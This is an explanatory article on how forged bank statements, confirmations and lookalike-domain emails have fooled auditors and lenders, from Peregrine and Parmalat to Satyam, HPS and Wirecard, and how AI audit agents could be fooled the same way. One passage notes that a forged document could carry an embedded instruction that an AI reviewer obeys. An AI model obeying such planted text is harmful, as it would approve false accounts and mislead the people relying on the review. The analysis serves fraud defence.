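# How forged evidence could deceive AI auditors and compliance reviewers

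## What auditors and compliance reviewers accept as evidence

In an audit, an outside accountant examines an organisation's accounts and gives a written opinion on whether they present a fair picture. Compliance reviewers check other claims, such as that a software supplier protects its customers' data, that a new bank customer is using their real name, or that a borrower earns what the application form shows. Auditors and compliance reviewers rarely witness the facts they judge. They work from documents and from replies by outsiders such as banks and customers, and people have forged both on a large scale. AI systems now do part of this work, which raises the question of how well they cope with forged evidence and which older defences still protect them.

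When a company reports £10 million in a bank account, the company is the reviewed party and the bank is the source, meaning the outside party that knows whether the claim is true. The reviewer is whoever judges the claim. Here that is an auditor, but in other cases it can be a lender or a compliance officer. The reviewer can also be an AI system (an AI reviewer).

### What an audit promises

The £10 million is one line in the accounts, but it involves several claims. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US-listed companies, categorizes such claims in its evidence standard, *AS 1105*. Under these categories, the auditor needs evidence that the money exists on the stated date, that the company holds the rights to it, that the amount is correct, that no other account or transaction is missing from the accounts, and that they describe the balance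 properly.

Audits provide "reasonable, not absolute, assurance", according to *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK. Auditors aim to reduce audit risk, the chance of approving accounts that contain a serious misstatement, to an acceptably low level. They judge how much evidence this takes based on how risky the item is and how good each piece of evidence is.

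Auditors have traditionally checked samples because nobody can check everything, a compromise that AB magazine's *Audit's not so secret agents* describes as old as auditing itself. If 2% of a company's 10,000 sales invoices are false, an auditor who draws 60 at random has about a 70% chance (1 − 0.98⁶⁰) of drawing at least one of them. This calculation leaves out whether the auditor would then recognise the invoice as false.

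The £10 million is a single bank balance, so the auditor has no need to sample. The PCAOB gives a small number of large items as a case for examining every one. The conclusion therefore depends on the quality of the evidence for that one figure. Under the same standard, more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so twelve monthly statements from one forger are worth little more than one.

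### How reviewers rank evidence

The PCAOB gives general comparisons of how reliable different kinds of evidence are, not a numbered ranking. Evidence from a knowledgeable source independent of the company is more reliable than evidence only from inside the company. Evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly, and original documents are more reliable than copies and scans. Together, these comparisons give roughly the order auditors use in practice.

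Evidence that the reviewer observes in person ranks highest. An auditor can count the stock in a warehouse but not a bank balance, which is an entry in the bank's computers. The nearest equivalent is direct access, where the auditor reads the bank's own records without going through the company. Watching the finance director log in to online banking is weaker evidence than it seems, because the company supplies the computer and opens the web page. The PCAOB also notes that observation covers only the moment when it takes place, and that people may behave differently when someone is watching. Still, in City AM's *AI-enhanced deception*, Esther Mallowah of the accountants' institute ICAEW warned that auditors may have to be present when companies generate key evidence if AI-enabled fraud becomes a greater risk.

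A confirmation, which is a written reply that the bank sends straight to the auditor, ranks next after observation. A separate PCAOB standard, AS 2310, governs confirmations. Documents that an outsider issued and the company passed on, such as a bank statement, rank below confirmations. The company's own records, in this case its cash ledger, rank last, along with what its staff tell the auditor. The PCAOB does not accept answers from company staff as sufficient on their own.

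Compliance reviews rely on the same kinds of evidence. The second column below covers the work behind a SOC 2 report, an accountant's report on whether a service company's security controls meet set criteria.

| Kind of evidence | Security review (SOC 2) | Identity check | Loan file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's own observation | The accountant watches staff remove a leaver's access | A clerk compares a face with a passport photo | A valuer visits the house |
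| Direct reply from an outsider | A screening company confirms that it vetted new staff | The issuing authority confirms the passport number | The employer confirms the salary to the lender |
| Outsider's document, passed on by the reviewed party | A security tester's report | An uploaded passport scan or utility bill | Uploaded payslips and bank statements |
| Reviewed party's own records | Written policies, screenshots of settings | Details typed into a form | Income stated on the application |

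Evidence can also drop in this ranking as it passes from one party to another. A SOC 2 report gives an outside auditor's professional opinion, but a customer usually gets it from the supplier as a PDF, so for the customer it belongs in the third row.

Much routine reviewing happens in that third row, where the PCAOB says an auditor is "not expected to be an expert in document authentication". The auditor has to do extra work only when something suggests that a document may not be authentic or that someone has changed its terms without disclosing it. A newer paragraph, .10A, covers electronic information that the company received from outsiders and gives to the auditor, such as cash receipts, shipping documents and purchase orders. For fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, the auditor must understand where this information came from and how the company handled it, and must then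 test either the information itself, for changes, or the company's controls over it.

The board has since relaxed the testing part of that rule. Under the PCAOB's *Policy Statement Regarding Implementation of Paragraph .10A of AS 1105, Audit Evidence* (2025), its inspectors will not object to missing tests if the auditor concludes there is no more than a remote possibility that a change has made the information unreliable. This seems sensible for ten thousand shipping notes from an honest company. But a competent forger tries to look like an honest company, and the auditor probably judges what is remote partly from the company's own description of its process.

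### What AI reviewers do in late 2026

The large audit firms are now using AI agents, systems that carry out several steps towards a goal with some autonomy, in ordinary audit work. EY (2026) announced in April that it was building agents into the platform that its 130,000 audit staff use on 160,000 audits, and that it expected the agents to support all audit activities by 2028. Their first jobs were fairly clerical: assigning tasks, requesting information, drafting review notes and summarising conclusions (Accounting Today, *EY embeds AI agents into audits*). EY expected them to start reconciling documents to external evidence within the year, which is more relevant to the risk of forged evidence.

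PwC has a tool for that job, called Evidence Match, and plans to use something similar for nearly all detailed testing, including cash. CFO Brew's *A look at PwC's next generation audit* (2025) reported that the firm hoped to have an end-to-end process with AI built in for audits of calendar 2026. KPMG went further in a trial, using 100 agents to review the accounts of a large UK-listed company while its human team audited the company as usual, according to Kobie's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (2026). Smaller firms are selling such work too. Cherry Hill Advisory now offers external quality assessments (outside reviews of a company's internal audit department) by a team made up mostly of AI agents, according to Gaetano's *Cherry Hill Advisory debuts AI agent-led EQAs* (2026).

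Less seems to be public about how AI reviewers work at lenders and compliance software companies. Lenders use software to read income and balances off payslips and statements, and compliance software companies sell products that collect and check the records behind a SOC 2 report. The basic sequence is much the same in each setting. For the £10 million it would run like this:

1. **Take in the files.** The company uploads a bank statement and its cash ledger. The system splits them into pieces and labels each piece, so that later steps can cite it.
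2. **Extract the fields.** A language model picks out the account holder, account number, date and closing balance.
3. **Match.** The system sets the closing balance beside the ledger figure and lists any difference.
4. **Judge.** The model decides whether an ordinary cause, such as a payment still in transit, explains the difference. If it is unsure, it refers the question to a person.
5. **Report.** The system drafts a working paper with a conclusion and citations to the labelled pieces.

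None of the five steps involves the bank, though a designer could add a step that contacts it.

The FRC gives a fuller example, a hypothetical tool that reads sales contracts. The model first extracts wording that may signal risk. The tool simply records plain signals, such as a refund clause or a contract length over a set limit. The model evaluates signals that need interpretation, such as whether control of the goods passes to the customer over time, using a separate prewritten prompt for each. A calculator then turns the signals into a risk score, and the contracts above a threshold become the sample that a human auditor tests. The FRC lists four ways the tool's output could be deficient, and a forged contract is not one of them: a badly specified prompt, a failure to extract the right content, a wrong evaluation, and a wrong weighting or threshold.

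The FRC's guidance covers the risks that AI tools add to an audit, and the ordinary rules on evidence still apply when auditors use them. The guidance recognises that misleading information can spoil a system's output. But its main remedy is to give the system complete and accurate sources, and when someone may be forging the evidence, the reviewer is still trying to establish whether the sources are accurate.

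The same gap is clearer in a research benchmark. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a company's transaction records and a financial statement, and asked them to find errors, explain them, cite the accounting standard and correct the statement. These models are old, so the scores are outdated, but the design is still informative. The researchers labelled a statement correct when it agreed with the transaction records, so if a company had forged both to agree, its statement would have been labelled correct.

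The firms' main selling point is that AI can test everything. Ingham (2026), in *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans in FTSE 250*, reported that Cath Burnet, KPMG UK's head of audit, compared it to stretching a net right across a river where auditors used to dip one in. Forgeries can no longer escape review by being left out of the sample, so in the invoice example the reviewer sees all 200 false invoices. If the reviewer had an independent 5% chance of spotting each one, the chance of missing all of them would be 0.95²⁰⁰, well under one in ten thousand. But the chances are unlikely to be independent if the same person forged all the invoices. A method that gets one fake invoice past the system will probably get all 200 past it. The FRC also cautions that testing a whole population may be less conclusive about each item than traditional detailed work on a sample.

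### Where a person still signs

In KPMG's trial, staff told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits, checked the work throughout and signed off the results, Kobie reports. EY's Marc Jeshonneck told Accounting Today that people will "still own decisions" once agents support the whole audit. The FRC says people remain accountable for audit quality, Hinks (2026) reported in *Auditors warned they remain accountable despite use of AI*. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms, published its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* in November 2026. Firms and their senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

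A signature establishes who is responsible for a mistake, but it is weaker evidence that a person looked at the document. In another of the FRC's examples, a tool summarises board minutes, but the auditor must still read the minutes. In the contract example, the auditor checks that the overall result fits their understanding of the company, but by default nobody reviews the tool's classification of each contract. A forged contract with a low risk score could therefore pass through such an audit without any human reading it.

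### Forgery, honest error and invention

A false figure of £10 million can get into a working paper in three ways. A bookkeeper may have typed an extra zero. The AI reviewer may have made the figure up, which the FRC calls a hallucination. Or someone may have forged a document, meaning they made or altered it so that it appears to come from someone who did not issue it in that form.

Comparison with other records tends to expose a bookkeeper's mistake, because nobody has adjusted those records to match it. An auditor can catch a figure the AI invented by opening the cited page and finding that the figure is not there. A forged statement passes both checks, because the forger can change the ledger to agree with it and the cited page does show £10 million. Safeguards against hallucination therefore give almost no protection against forged evidence, however good they get.

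It is hard to tell how common such forgery is. Rakesh Shaunak, chief executive of the audit firm MHA, told City AM that the firm had not seen a widespread increase in clients deliberately supplying falsified data. This is some evidence against such an increase, but it covers only the forgeries MHA noticed.

### Document, channel and source

What a forger can achieve depends on what they control. At a minimum, a company that controls only the document can edit a genuine bank statement for £1 million to read £10 million. It can also add an embedded instruction, which is text that an AI reviewer may obey as a command instead of reading as evidence. In either case the bank still has the true balance on record, and a reviewer who reaches the bank will learn it.

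The channel is the route evidence takes from the source to the reviewer. Suppose the auditor distrusts the bank statement and writes to the bank at an email address the company provided. If the company's accomplice reads that mailbox, the accomplice can reply confirming the £10 million without the bank ever seeing the question. The auditor then files the reply as a confirmation, which ranks well above a bank statement. When a company uploads its evidence to an AI reviewer, it controls both the document and the channel from the start.

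Forgery is hardest to defend against when the forger controls the source. If a bank employee colludes by knowingly signing a false reply, the letterhead is genuine and the reply comes from the bank's real address, so no inspection of the file or its route will reveal the fraud. This is also the hardest kind of forgery to arrange. One person can edit a PDF alone, but collusion requires a bank employee who is willing to risk prison and who may later expose the forger.

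## How false confirmations reached human auditors

A confirmation is stronger evidence than a bank statement because the source is meant to send it directly to the reviewer. Reviewers have still accepted false confirmations, sometimes for years, that the bank or customer had no part in writing. The reviewed party can intercept the request before it reaches the source, and can send a reply in the source's name. Most schemes need both steps, since a reviewer who gets no reply will probably ask again.

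In the four cases below, the party that supposedly sent the false confirmations is not known to have been involved. Parmalat's administrator sued Bank of America and Peregrine's customers sued US Bank, but neither bank is known to have helped forge a confirmation. In the case of Wirecard, the German payments company that collapsed in 2020, by contrast, prosecutors accused an outside party of issuing false confirmations itself. The Peregrine, Parmalat and Satyam cases ended in confessions or criminal convictions. The most recent case, involving the lender HPS, still consists of allegations.

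### Peregrine: the bank's address on a forged statement

Peregrine Financial Group was a futures broker in Cedar Falls, Iowa. A futures broker must keep its customers' money apart from its own, and the National Futures Association (NFA), the industry's self-regulatory body, checks that it does. For nearly twenty years Peregrine's founder, Russell Wasendorf, took customers' money and hid the shortfall in the firm's customer account at US Bank with forged statements.

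Wasendorf described the method in a signed confession, which federal prosecutors quoted in their criminal complaint of July 2012. Nobody else at Peregrine saw the real bank statements. Within hours of each one arriving, Wasendorf made a false version and gave that to the accounts department. When auditors and regulators began posting confirmation forms to banks, he rented a post office box and printed its address on the forged statements as the bank's. The auditors posted their forms to the box, and Wasendorf filled in the balance he needed, forged a bank officer's signature and posted them back.

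The forged statement gave the auditor both a false balance and the address for confirming it. In the audit file, the statement and the confirmation would have looked like evidence from two sources, the second an independent outsider, but both came from Wasendorf. The auditor did not check whether the post office box belonged to US Bank, which a call to the bank on a number from the telephone directory would have settled.

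According to press accounts after the collapse, the fraud was nearly discovered at least once, in 2011, when the real bank gave the NFA a balance of less than $10 million. A second message soon followed with a figure above $200 million, and the NFA's examiners accepted it as correct. Two replies from one bank that differ by a factor of more than twenty are hard to explain innocently, and the obvious next step was to ask the bank which one it had sent.

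The fraud ended after the NFA changed how it contacted the bank. In 2012 it moved to an electronic service that sends the auditor's question to the bank through a contact the service has established itself. The NFA's staff had not become better at recognising forged statements, but they no longer relied on the postal address printed on one. Peregrine had to authorise the bank to answer, and Wasendorf eventually agreed. Shortly afterwards, on 9 July 2012, he attempted suicide and left the confession. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator, alleged in its complaint that Peregrine had just reported more than $220 million in customer funds when it held about $5 million. Wasendorf pleaded guilty, and a judge sentenced him to 50 years.

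### Parmalat: a letter from Bank of America

Parmalat, an Italian dairy group, collapsed in December 2003 over a Bank of America account that did not exist. The account supposedly belonged to Bonlat, a Cayman Islands subsidiary, and held about €3.95 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2002. Bonlat's auditor, Grant Thornton's Italian member firm, asked for confirmation of the balance and received a letter on Bank of America letterhead, dated 6 March 2003, that matched Bonlat's figure. In its complaint against Parmalat, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that the auditors had relied on this false confirmation when they approved Bonlat's accounts.

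According to published accounts, the auditors sent their request through Parmalat's own mail service. If that is right, the company could have removed the envelope before it left the building, even if it was correctly addressed. Parmalat staff then forged the reply using a scanned copy of the bank's letterhead.

The letter also gained credibility in the group audit. Deloitte's Italian firm audited the group as a whole and relied on Grant Thornton's work for Bonlat. At that level the forged evidence appeared as another auditor's conclusion, so someone reading the group accounts had no particular reason to ask how the letter had reached Grant Thornton.

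Parmalat's struggle to repay a €150 million bond in December 2003 was better evidence of its finances than its paperwork, which showed Bonlat holding more than twenty times that amount in one account. Bank of America itself was then asked about the account, and it replied that Bonlat had no such account and that the letter was not authentic. Parmalat announced this on 19 December and entered insolvency proceedings within days.

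Parmalat is a less clear example of a deceived reviewer than Peregrine because its auditors may not have been deceived. Italian police arrested two Grant Thornton partners at the end of 2003, and prosecutors accused them of helping to set up the scheme, though the firm at first described itself as a victim. A complicit auditor would have no reason to care whose mailroom handled a confirmation request. The case still shows that an honest bank offers no protection if the request never reaches it.

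### Satyam: auditors who let the client carry the post

Satyam Computer Services, an Indian outsourcing company, had shares listed in New York, so its audits fell under US rules. In January 2009 its chairman, Ramalinga Raju, wrote to the board that about 50.4 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion) of the 53.6 billion in cash and bank balances in the latest accounts did not exist.

Satyam's auditors were Indian affiliates of PricewaterhouseCoopers. They had bank confirmations on file, but the SEC found in 2011 that they had left it entirely to Satyam's management to deliver the requests and collect the replies. Management could therefore supply false replies without a false postal address or a cover story. The SEC also found that staff at the affiliates routinely let other clients handle confirmations the same way, and that they rarely if ever followed up with the banks.

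Auditing rules already required auditors to keep control of confirmations by communicating directly with the outside party, which in practice meant sending requests without involving company staff, according to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on the Auditor's Use of Confirmation* (2023). The affiliates settled with the SEC and the PCAOB for a total of $7.5 million, without admitting or denying the findings.

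No reviewer uncovered the fraud. Raju confessed after a plan for Satyam to buy two companies connected with his family failed. He described the plan as a last attempt to replace the imaginary assets with real ones. In 2015 a court in Hyderabad convicted Raju and nine others, including two partners in the audit firm, and the defendants appealed. As with Parmalat, people have disputed how far the auditors were victims. But even an honest auditor who handled the post the way the SEC described would have learned only what Satyam wanted the banks to say.

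### HPS: the loans and the invoices behind them

In the most recent case, the false replies allegedly came by email. HPS Investment Partners, a private credit firm (one that lends investors' money directly to companies), began lending to businesses owned by telecoms executive Bankim Brahmbhatt in September 2020. Its lending grew to about $385 million in early 2021 and about $430 million by August 2024, and the French bank BNP Paribas funded nearly half, according to The Week's *How did Indian-origin Bankim Brahmbhatt allegedly defraud BlackRock of $500 million?*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. HPS took the riskiest portion, hoping for double-digit returns, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Fraud Fears Loom After BlackRock’s HPS Zeros Out Bad Loan* (2025). BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, bought HPS in 2025.

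The lenders accuse Brahmbhatt of inventing the collateral. He disputes the allegations through his lawyer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India-Origin CEO Faces $500M Fraud Lawsuit in US Telecom Loan Dispute*. Most of what follows comes from the lenders, the companies' new management or unnamed people who spoke to reporters, and it has not been tested at trial.

The collateral consisted of receivables, meaning money that customers owe on unpaid invoices. Brahmbhatt's companies said that large carriers such as T-Mobile, Telstra and Telecom Italia Sparkle owed them for telecom services. Eden's *The $430 Million Email* describes how the borrower would periodically send a schedule of eligible invoices and draw loans against the total, with new invoices replacing old ones as customers supposedly paid. Under this arrangement, a lender has to keep checking whether each carrier really owes the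 amount listed.

In many financing programmes of this type, the lender doesn't ask the carrier to confirm the debt. Trade Treasury Payments, a trade publication, says some run on a "non-notification basis", meaning the customer never learns that anyone has borrowed against what it owes. The lender then relies on documents from the borrower. HPS, by contrast, had what appeared to be replies from the customers themselves.

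### The lookalike domains

The replies came from lookalike domains, internet addresses registered to resemble those of real organisations. The best-documented example involves BICS, a Belgian telecom company whose real domain is bics.com. Nicholson reports in *BlackRock’s HPS Among Lenders Suing Telecom Exec for Alleged $500M Fraud* that the lenders' August 2025 complaint cites emails, sent from belgacomics.com and similar domains, that purported to confirm more than $26 million of receivables.

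Whoever chose the domain belgacomics.com chose well. BICS began as the international carrier business of Belgacom, Belgium's former telephone monopoly, so the address has no misspelling to catch and might look especially natural to someone who knew the company's history. Ordinary email security would not have helped much, because it can establish that a message came from belgacomics.com but not that the domain has any connection to BICS. Checking that requires getting BICS's real domain from a source other than the email.

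Bar & Bench's *Gujarat High Court freezes Bankai Group CEO's assets* reports allegations that investigators later identified 26 fabricated confirmation emails in the names of 18 telecom companies, covering about $158 million of receivables. That is a little over a third of the $430 million that HPS had lent by August 2024, so these emails alone cannot establish that all the collateral was false. The lenders nonetheless allege that "many, if not all" of the receivables were non-existent.

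It is unclear whether the lenders or Brahmbhatt's side wrote first. Eden states as fact that HPS wrote to customers at addresses Brahmbhatt had provided and that people under his control replied. But Eden runs a company that sells technology to factoring firms (businesses that buy unpaid invoices) and gives no sources. The Week reports that Brahmbhatt's team used the fake domains to send confirmations directly to the lenders. NDTV's *Indian-Origin CEO Hits BlackRock With "Breathtaking" $500-Million Fraud* (2025), also drawing on the Wall Street Journal, refers to customer emails "provided by" Brahmbhatt's firms, which could mean either addresses or finished messages. In every version, the borrower's side supplied the addresses or the messages, and the lenders accepted them as the customers'.

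Other documents supported the emails. The complaint lists contracts with Telecom Italia Sparkle, BICS, Telstra and Taiwan Mobile whose signatures the lenders believe are false. An invoice, a contract and a customer's email could therefore have agreed simply because the same people produced all three.

Checking payments might have exposed the scheme earlier, since invented customers don't pay bills. The lenders allege that the companies used new borrowing to pay the interest on older loans, which the lenders called a "one-victim Ponzi scheme". Eden adds that loan money passed through the accounts meant for customers' payments, which made it look as if customers were paying. Eden is right that nobody can fabricate a transfer from T-Mobile's treasury, but also says the lenders saw money arrive and took it for customers' money, so a payment only helps if the reviewer finds out which account it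 came from.

### What Deloitte and CBIZ did

NDTV, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that HPS hired Deloitte at the start of the lending to verify the assets of Carriox, one of Brahmbhatt's financing companies, through random checks with customers, and that the accounting firm CBIZ later carried out annual audits. Neither firm had commented publicly. Eden gives a harsher account, in which Deloitte and CBIZ compared the borrower's invoices with the borrower's own contracts and emails, and nobody had the job of telephoning T-Mobile.

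The two versions conflict unless Deloitte's customer checks used contact details supplied by the borrower. They may well have, but nothing public establishes it. The dates are also a reason for caution, because the later investigation found false customer emails over the previous two years, from roughly mid-2023, while Deloitte's checks came at the start of the lending, in or around 2020. Some of the allegedly forged contracts go back to 2018, so the deception could easily have been running when Deloitte made its checks, but the public record does not include any false reply to Deloitte.

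CBIZ's annual audits presumably overlapped with the two years of false emails but did not uncover the fraud. After the alarm, HPS hired CBIZ again, this time with the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and within days or weeks their review concluded that every customer email the borrower had provided over those two years was fraudulent. The most likely explanation for the difference is that accountants doing an annual audit can check whether the records agree with one another, whereas in July 2025 they were checking whether belgacomics.com belonged to BICS.

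A third firm, Alter Domus, acted as the lenders' agent and looked after the collateral. Eden writes that Alter Domus checked whether the borrower's arithmetic was right, whether too much of the debt came from one customer, and whether invoices were too old. These are reasonable checks on an honest schedule of invoices, but someone inventing invoices can invent ones that pass.

### How the addresses came to light

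In July 2025, nearly five years after the first loan, an HPS employee noticed something wrong with the email addresses used to verify invoices. No published account names the employee or explains what prompted the closer look. The Week reports that it happened during routine verification. Trade Treasury Payments describes discrepancies in both invoice records and correspondence.

HPS put its concerns to Brahmbhatt, who reportedly told the firm not to worry and later stopped answering its calls. An employee who went to the companies' offices in Garden City, New York, found them locked and empty. According to the complaint, Brahmbhatt and his affiliates gave the lenders' auditor more fabricated emails that July, after the lenders had confronted them. When a reviewer takes a suspicion about evidence back to the party that supplied it, an innocent company would clear up the confusion, but a guilty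 one learns what the reviewer is looking at and can produce more false evidence.

The lenders got useful answers by bypassing the borrower and contacting the carriers directly. Several carriers reportedly did not recognise the transactions. A member of BICS's security staff told Quinn Emanuel in writing that the company had no connection with the emails, and called them "a confirmed fraud attempt". BICS could presumably have told anyone who contacted it in the previous two years much the same thing.

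Eden thinks a factoring firm would have caught this in an afternoon, because its clerk would have phoned the customer before buying the invoice. That seems optimistic, since by Eden's own figures only about 20% of factoring firms keep verifying invoices throughout a relationship, and spot checks on 5–10% of invoices are common. A phone call also works only if the clerk finds the number independently, because a borrower that can supply a false email address can also supply a false telephone number. Eden argues more persuasively that attention fades, and that the five hundredth invoice is approved without the scrutiny the first one received.

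### Proceedings up to late 2026

Alter Domus sued Brahmbhatt in New York in August 2025 on the lenders' behalf. In a separate case, a Delaware court froze the group's assets and barred transfers above $5,000 without the lenders' consent, according to Wireless Estimator's *The great telecom invoice factoring illusion*. Bondoro recorded that Broadband Telecom and its affiliates filed for bankruptcy on 12 August. Brahmbhatt also filed for personal bankruptcy. The filings listed about $552.7 million in secured debt to HPS.

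That November, federal prosecutors in Brooklyn were examining at least two of the companies and their owner, according to an unnamed source cited in Bloomberg Law's *US Probes Telecom Companies That Borrowed From BlackRock’s HPS* (2025). Nicholson also reports an FBI criminal investigation. Neither report mentions charges.

The people now running the bankrupt companies face a version of the lenders' problem. Bankai Infotech, an Indian supplier that shares its name with Brahmbhatt's Bankai Group, keeps the companies' emails and customer data under an outsourcing agreement. The restructuring officer therefore had to ask the court for permission to examine the supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Telco Company Accused of Fraud by HPS Seeks to Subpoena Vendor* (2025). ElevenFlo, which summarises bankruptcy dockets, reports that by June 2026 the dispute included claims that someone had accessed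 or wiped servers after the bankruptcy filing.

The restructuring officer was also investigating bad-debt write-offs of roughly $446–641 million, dated 1 June 2025. A write-off records that a company no longer expects a customer to pay. If the date is genuine, the companies wrote off this debt about a month before HPS questioned the email addresses. But someone could have entered the write-offs later and backdated them, which is one reason the investigators want the servers. In September 2026 the bankruptcy court extended the companies' deadlines for proposing a plan into 2027, after they said they needed more time to verify their books independently (ElevenFlo's *Broadband Telecom Wins Third Plan Exclusivity Extension Into 2027* (2026)).

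In the autumn the companies took their claims against their former owner abroad. The US bankruptcy court permitted proceedings in India on 15 October, the Singapore High Court granted an asset freeze on 23 October, and on 2 November the High Court in Gujarat froze assets of Brahmbhatt and associates, Bar & Bench reports. The companies are seeking about $243 million in India. A court-appointed officer had traced about $190 million to an affiliated company in Mauritius. The Gujarat judge found a *prima facie* case, meaning that the claims looked strong enough to justify protecting the assets in the meantime, without deciding whether the fraud took place.

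### The reviewed party's route to its own witness

| | Peregrine | Parmalat | Satyam | HPS (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | How much customer money is in the account? | Does Bonlat hold €3.95 billion? | How much cash does Satyam hold? | Do these carriers owe these invoices? |
| Impersonated source | US Bank | Bank of America | Satyam's banks | BICS, Telstra and other carriers |
| Who supplied the address or carried the request | Wasendorf, through the address on forged statements | Parmalat's mail service, by published accounts | Satyam's management | The borrower's side |
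| Route of the reply | Posted back by Wasendorf | Forged letter made by Parmalat staff | Handed over by Satyam's management | Emails from lookalike domains |
| What the reviewer failed to check | Whose post office box it was | Whether the request had reached the bank | The replies, with the banks themselves | Each carrier's real domain |
| How it ended | The NFA changed to electronic confirmation | Bank of America disowned the letter | The chairman confessed | An employee noticed the addresses, and carriers disowned the debts |

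In each case, the company under review chose or controlled how reviewers reached the third party meant to confirm its claims. Satyam's auditors, and apparently Parmalat's, let the company handle their confirmation requests, which they needed to mail themselves. Peregrine's auditors did mail their own forms, but that alone could not keep the forms from going to Wasendorf. They and HPS needed an address from a source other than the company's papers.

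The quality of the forgeries seems to have mattered fairly little. Wasendorf's statements fooled people for almost twenty years, but one honest reply from US Bank would have exposed them if the examiners had taken it seriously. These are also only the cases that came to light, Satyam's because its chairman confessed, so nobody knows how many false confirmations remain in audit files.

An AI reviewer could repeat Peregrine's mistake without anyone noticing. Suppose a designer adds the step missing from the basic sequence and has the system email each customer to confirm its debt. If the system takes the email addresses from the uploaded invoices, it will send every request wherever the forger wants.

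## When the outside party takes part in the deception

An AI reviewer that found every customer's address for itself would avoid Peregrine's trap, but it would still depend on the person at that address telling the truth. If a bank employee is colluding with the company, the reply will confirm the £10 million whether or not the money exists. The reviewer would learn nothing about the balance from that reply, however securely it was sent.

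### Who inside the source is lying

The reviewer's chances of recovering from a false reply depend on who at the source is responsible for it.

At worst, the whole institution is corrupt because its owner or senior managers have decided to lie. A reviewer who phones a second person there will hear the same story or be transferred back to the first person. This is easiest to arrange in a very small firm, where only one person has to agree. When the whole institution is corrupt, the reviewer has to look for evidence outside it, such as the records of a bank it uses.

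A reviewer can more easily get past a single corrupt employee in an otherwise honest bank. The bank's records are still correct, and any colleague who looked up the account would see the true balance, so the lie lasts only while the reviewer's questions keep going to the same person. Such an employee can be senior, and risks a long prison sentence. CNA's *Ex-Credit Suisse VP who forged bank letters in multimillion-dollar case* (2026) reports that an appeal judge in Singapore cut the sentence of Soh Yuan-Yi, a former vice-president at the bank, from 13 years to ten years and seven months.

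Trustees, brokers and payment agents manage assets for other people. A reviewer may accept the word of one of these middlemen without checking the underlying record, which another organisation keeps. The middleman can lie, but an honest one can also mislead the reviewer by repeating someone else's false statement.

These categories overlap. In the Wirecard case, the outside party was a middleman and also a small firm whose director was lying.

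### Wirecard's escrow money

Wirecard, based near Munich, processed payments between merchants, banks and card companies. It joined the DAX, Germany's main share index, in 2018. Much of its reported business came from three partner companies in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, which supposedly handled card payments for it in Asia.

Wirecard told its auditor, EY, that large sums from this business sat in escrow accounts, where a trustee holds money for others until agreed conditions are met. The stated purpose was to cover claims that might arise from the partners' payments. Because the trustee held the accounts, the balances did not have to appear on Wirecard's own bank statements, which made them easier to invent.

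The trustee was Citadelle Corporate Services, a Singapore accounting and corporate secretarial firm. Its director, R Shanmugaratnam, knew Wirecard through James O'Sullivan, a British businessman for whom Citadelle looked after 30 companies. Prosecutors described O'Sullivan as a long-time friend and business partner of Jan Marsalek, Wirecard's chief operating officer.

Alkhatib (2026), in *Jail for Singaporean, Briton over offences linked to Wirecard*, gives the sequence for one set of letters, from the prosecution's court documents:

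1. On 23 February 2016, EY asked Citadelle to confirm every balance it held for Wirecard and its subsidiaries at the end of 2015.
2. In March, Marsalek sent Shanmugaratnam a document with draft wording for the replies.
3. Shanmugaratnam put the wording into three letters on Citadelle's letterhead. Each letter covered an escrow account with a supposed balance of between €30 million and a little over €66 million.
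4. On 29 March he emailed the letters to EY, and EY Germany acknowledged them the same day.

Citadelle was not holding these sums. But EY's question had reached the real trustee, which replied without going through Wirecard. Nobody had to impersonate Citadelle, unlike in the HPS case, where the false emails allegedly came from people pretending to be the carriers' staff.

Wirecard did handle some of the later letters itself. In May 2016 Oliver Bellenhaus, who ran its Dubai subsidiary, asked Shanmugaratnam to confirm a further €41.5 million and supplied the wording. Shanmugaratnam emailed the resulting letters to Bellenhaus. An auditor who knew they had come through Bellenhaus would have had good reason to distrust them, but that objection does not apply to the March letters.

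Shanmugaratnam issued 13 false letters between March 2016 and April 2018, covering more than €1.1 billion, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026). The letters span three financial years, so the total may count some supposed balances more than once. The court found that he wanted to keep up a business relationship with O'Sullivan, Marsalek and Bellenhaus. If that was his only motive, Wirecard obtained the letters in return for little more than that relationship.

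A source can also falsely reassure a reviewer without knowing much. Shanmugaratnam's brother Thilagaratnam was the sole director of another company, Strategic Corporate Investments, which O'Sullivan owned. The Singapore Police Force's *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence* (2024) records that Thilagaratnam pleaded guilty to failing to use reasonable diligence when he signed letters to Wirecard, and was jailed for four weeks. His offence was carelessness rather than collusion, and a reviewer cannot tell from a letter whether the signatory checked the facts.

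### What EY had on file

For the 2015 accounts, the file would have contained EY's own request, three signed letters on the trustee's letterhead, the trustee's covering email and EY's acknowledgement. The balances presumably agreed with Wirecard's ledger, since Wirecard's managers had supplied the wording. A reviewer with only these papers would have found little wrong with them. A five-week wait for a reply is not unusual, and the shared wording is weak evidence of deception because auditors themselves often send out forms for the source to complete.

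A careful reader could have noticed that Citadelle was not a bank. If it held tens of millions of euros in trust, the money had to be in an account at some bank, and that bank would have its own record.

The Financial Times reported in June 2020 that the bank was supposed to be OCBC, one of Singapore's largest, and that EY had not asked it for a confirmation during the audits for 2016 to 2018. EY had instead relied on documents and screenshots from the trustee and from Wirecard. Singapore has strict bank secrecy rules, and the account holder would have been Citadelle, so OCBC would probably have needed Citadelle's permission to answer. But a trustee with a genuine account has little reason to refuse permission, and a refusal would have left EY with a very large balance it could not confirm.

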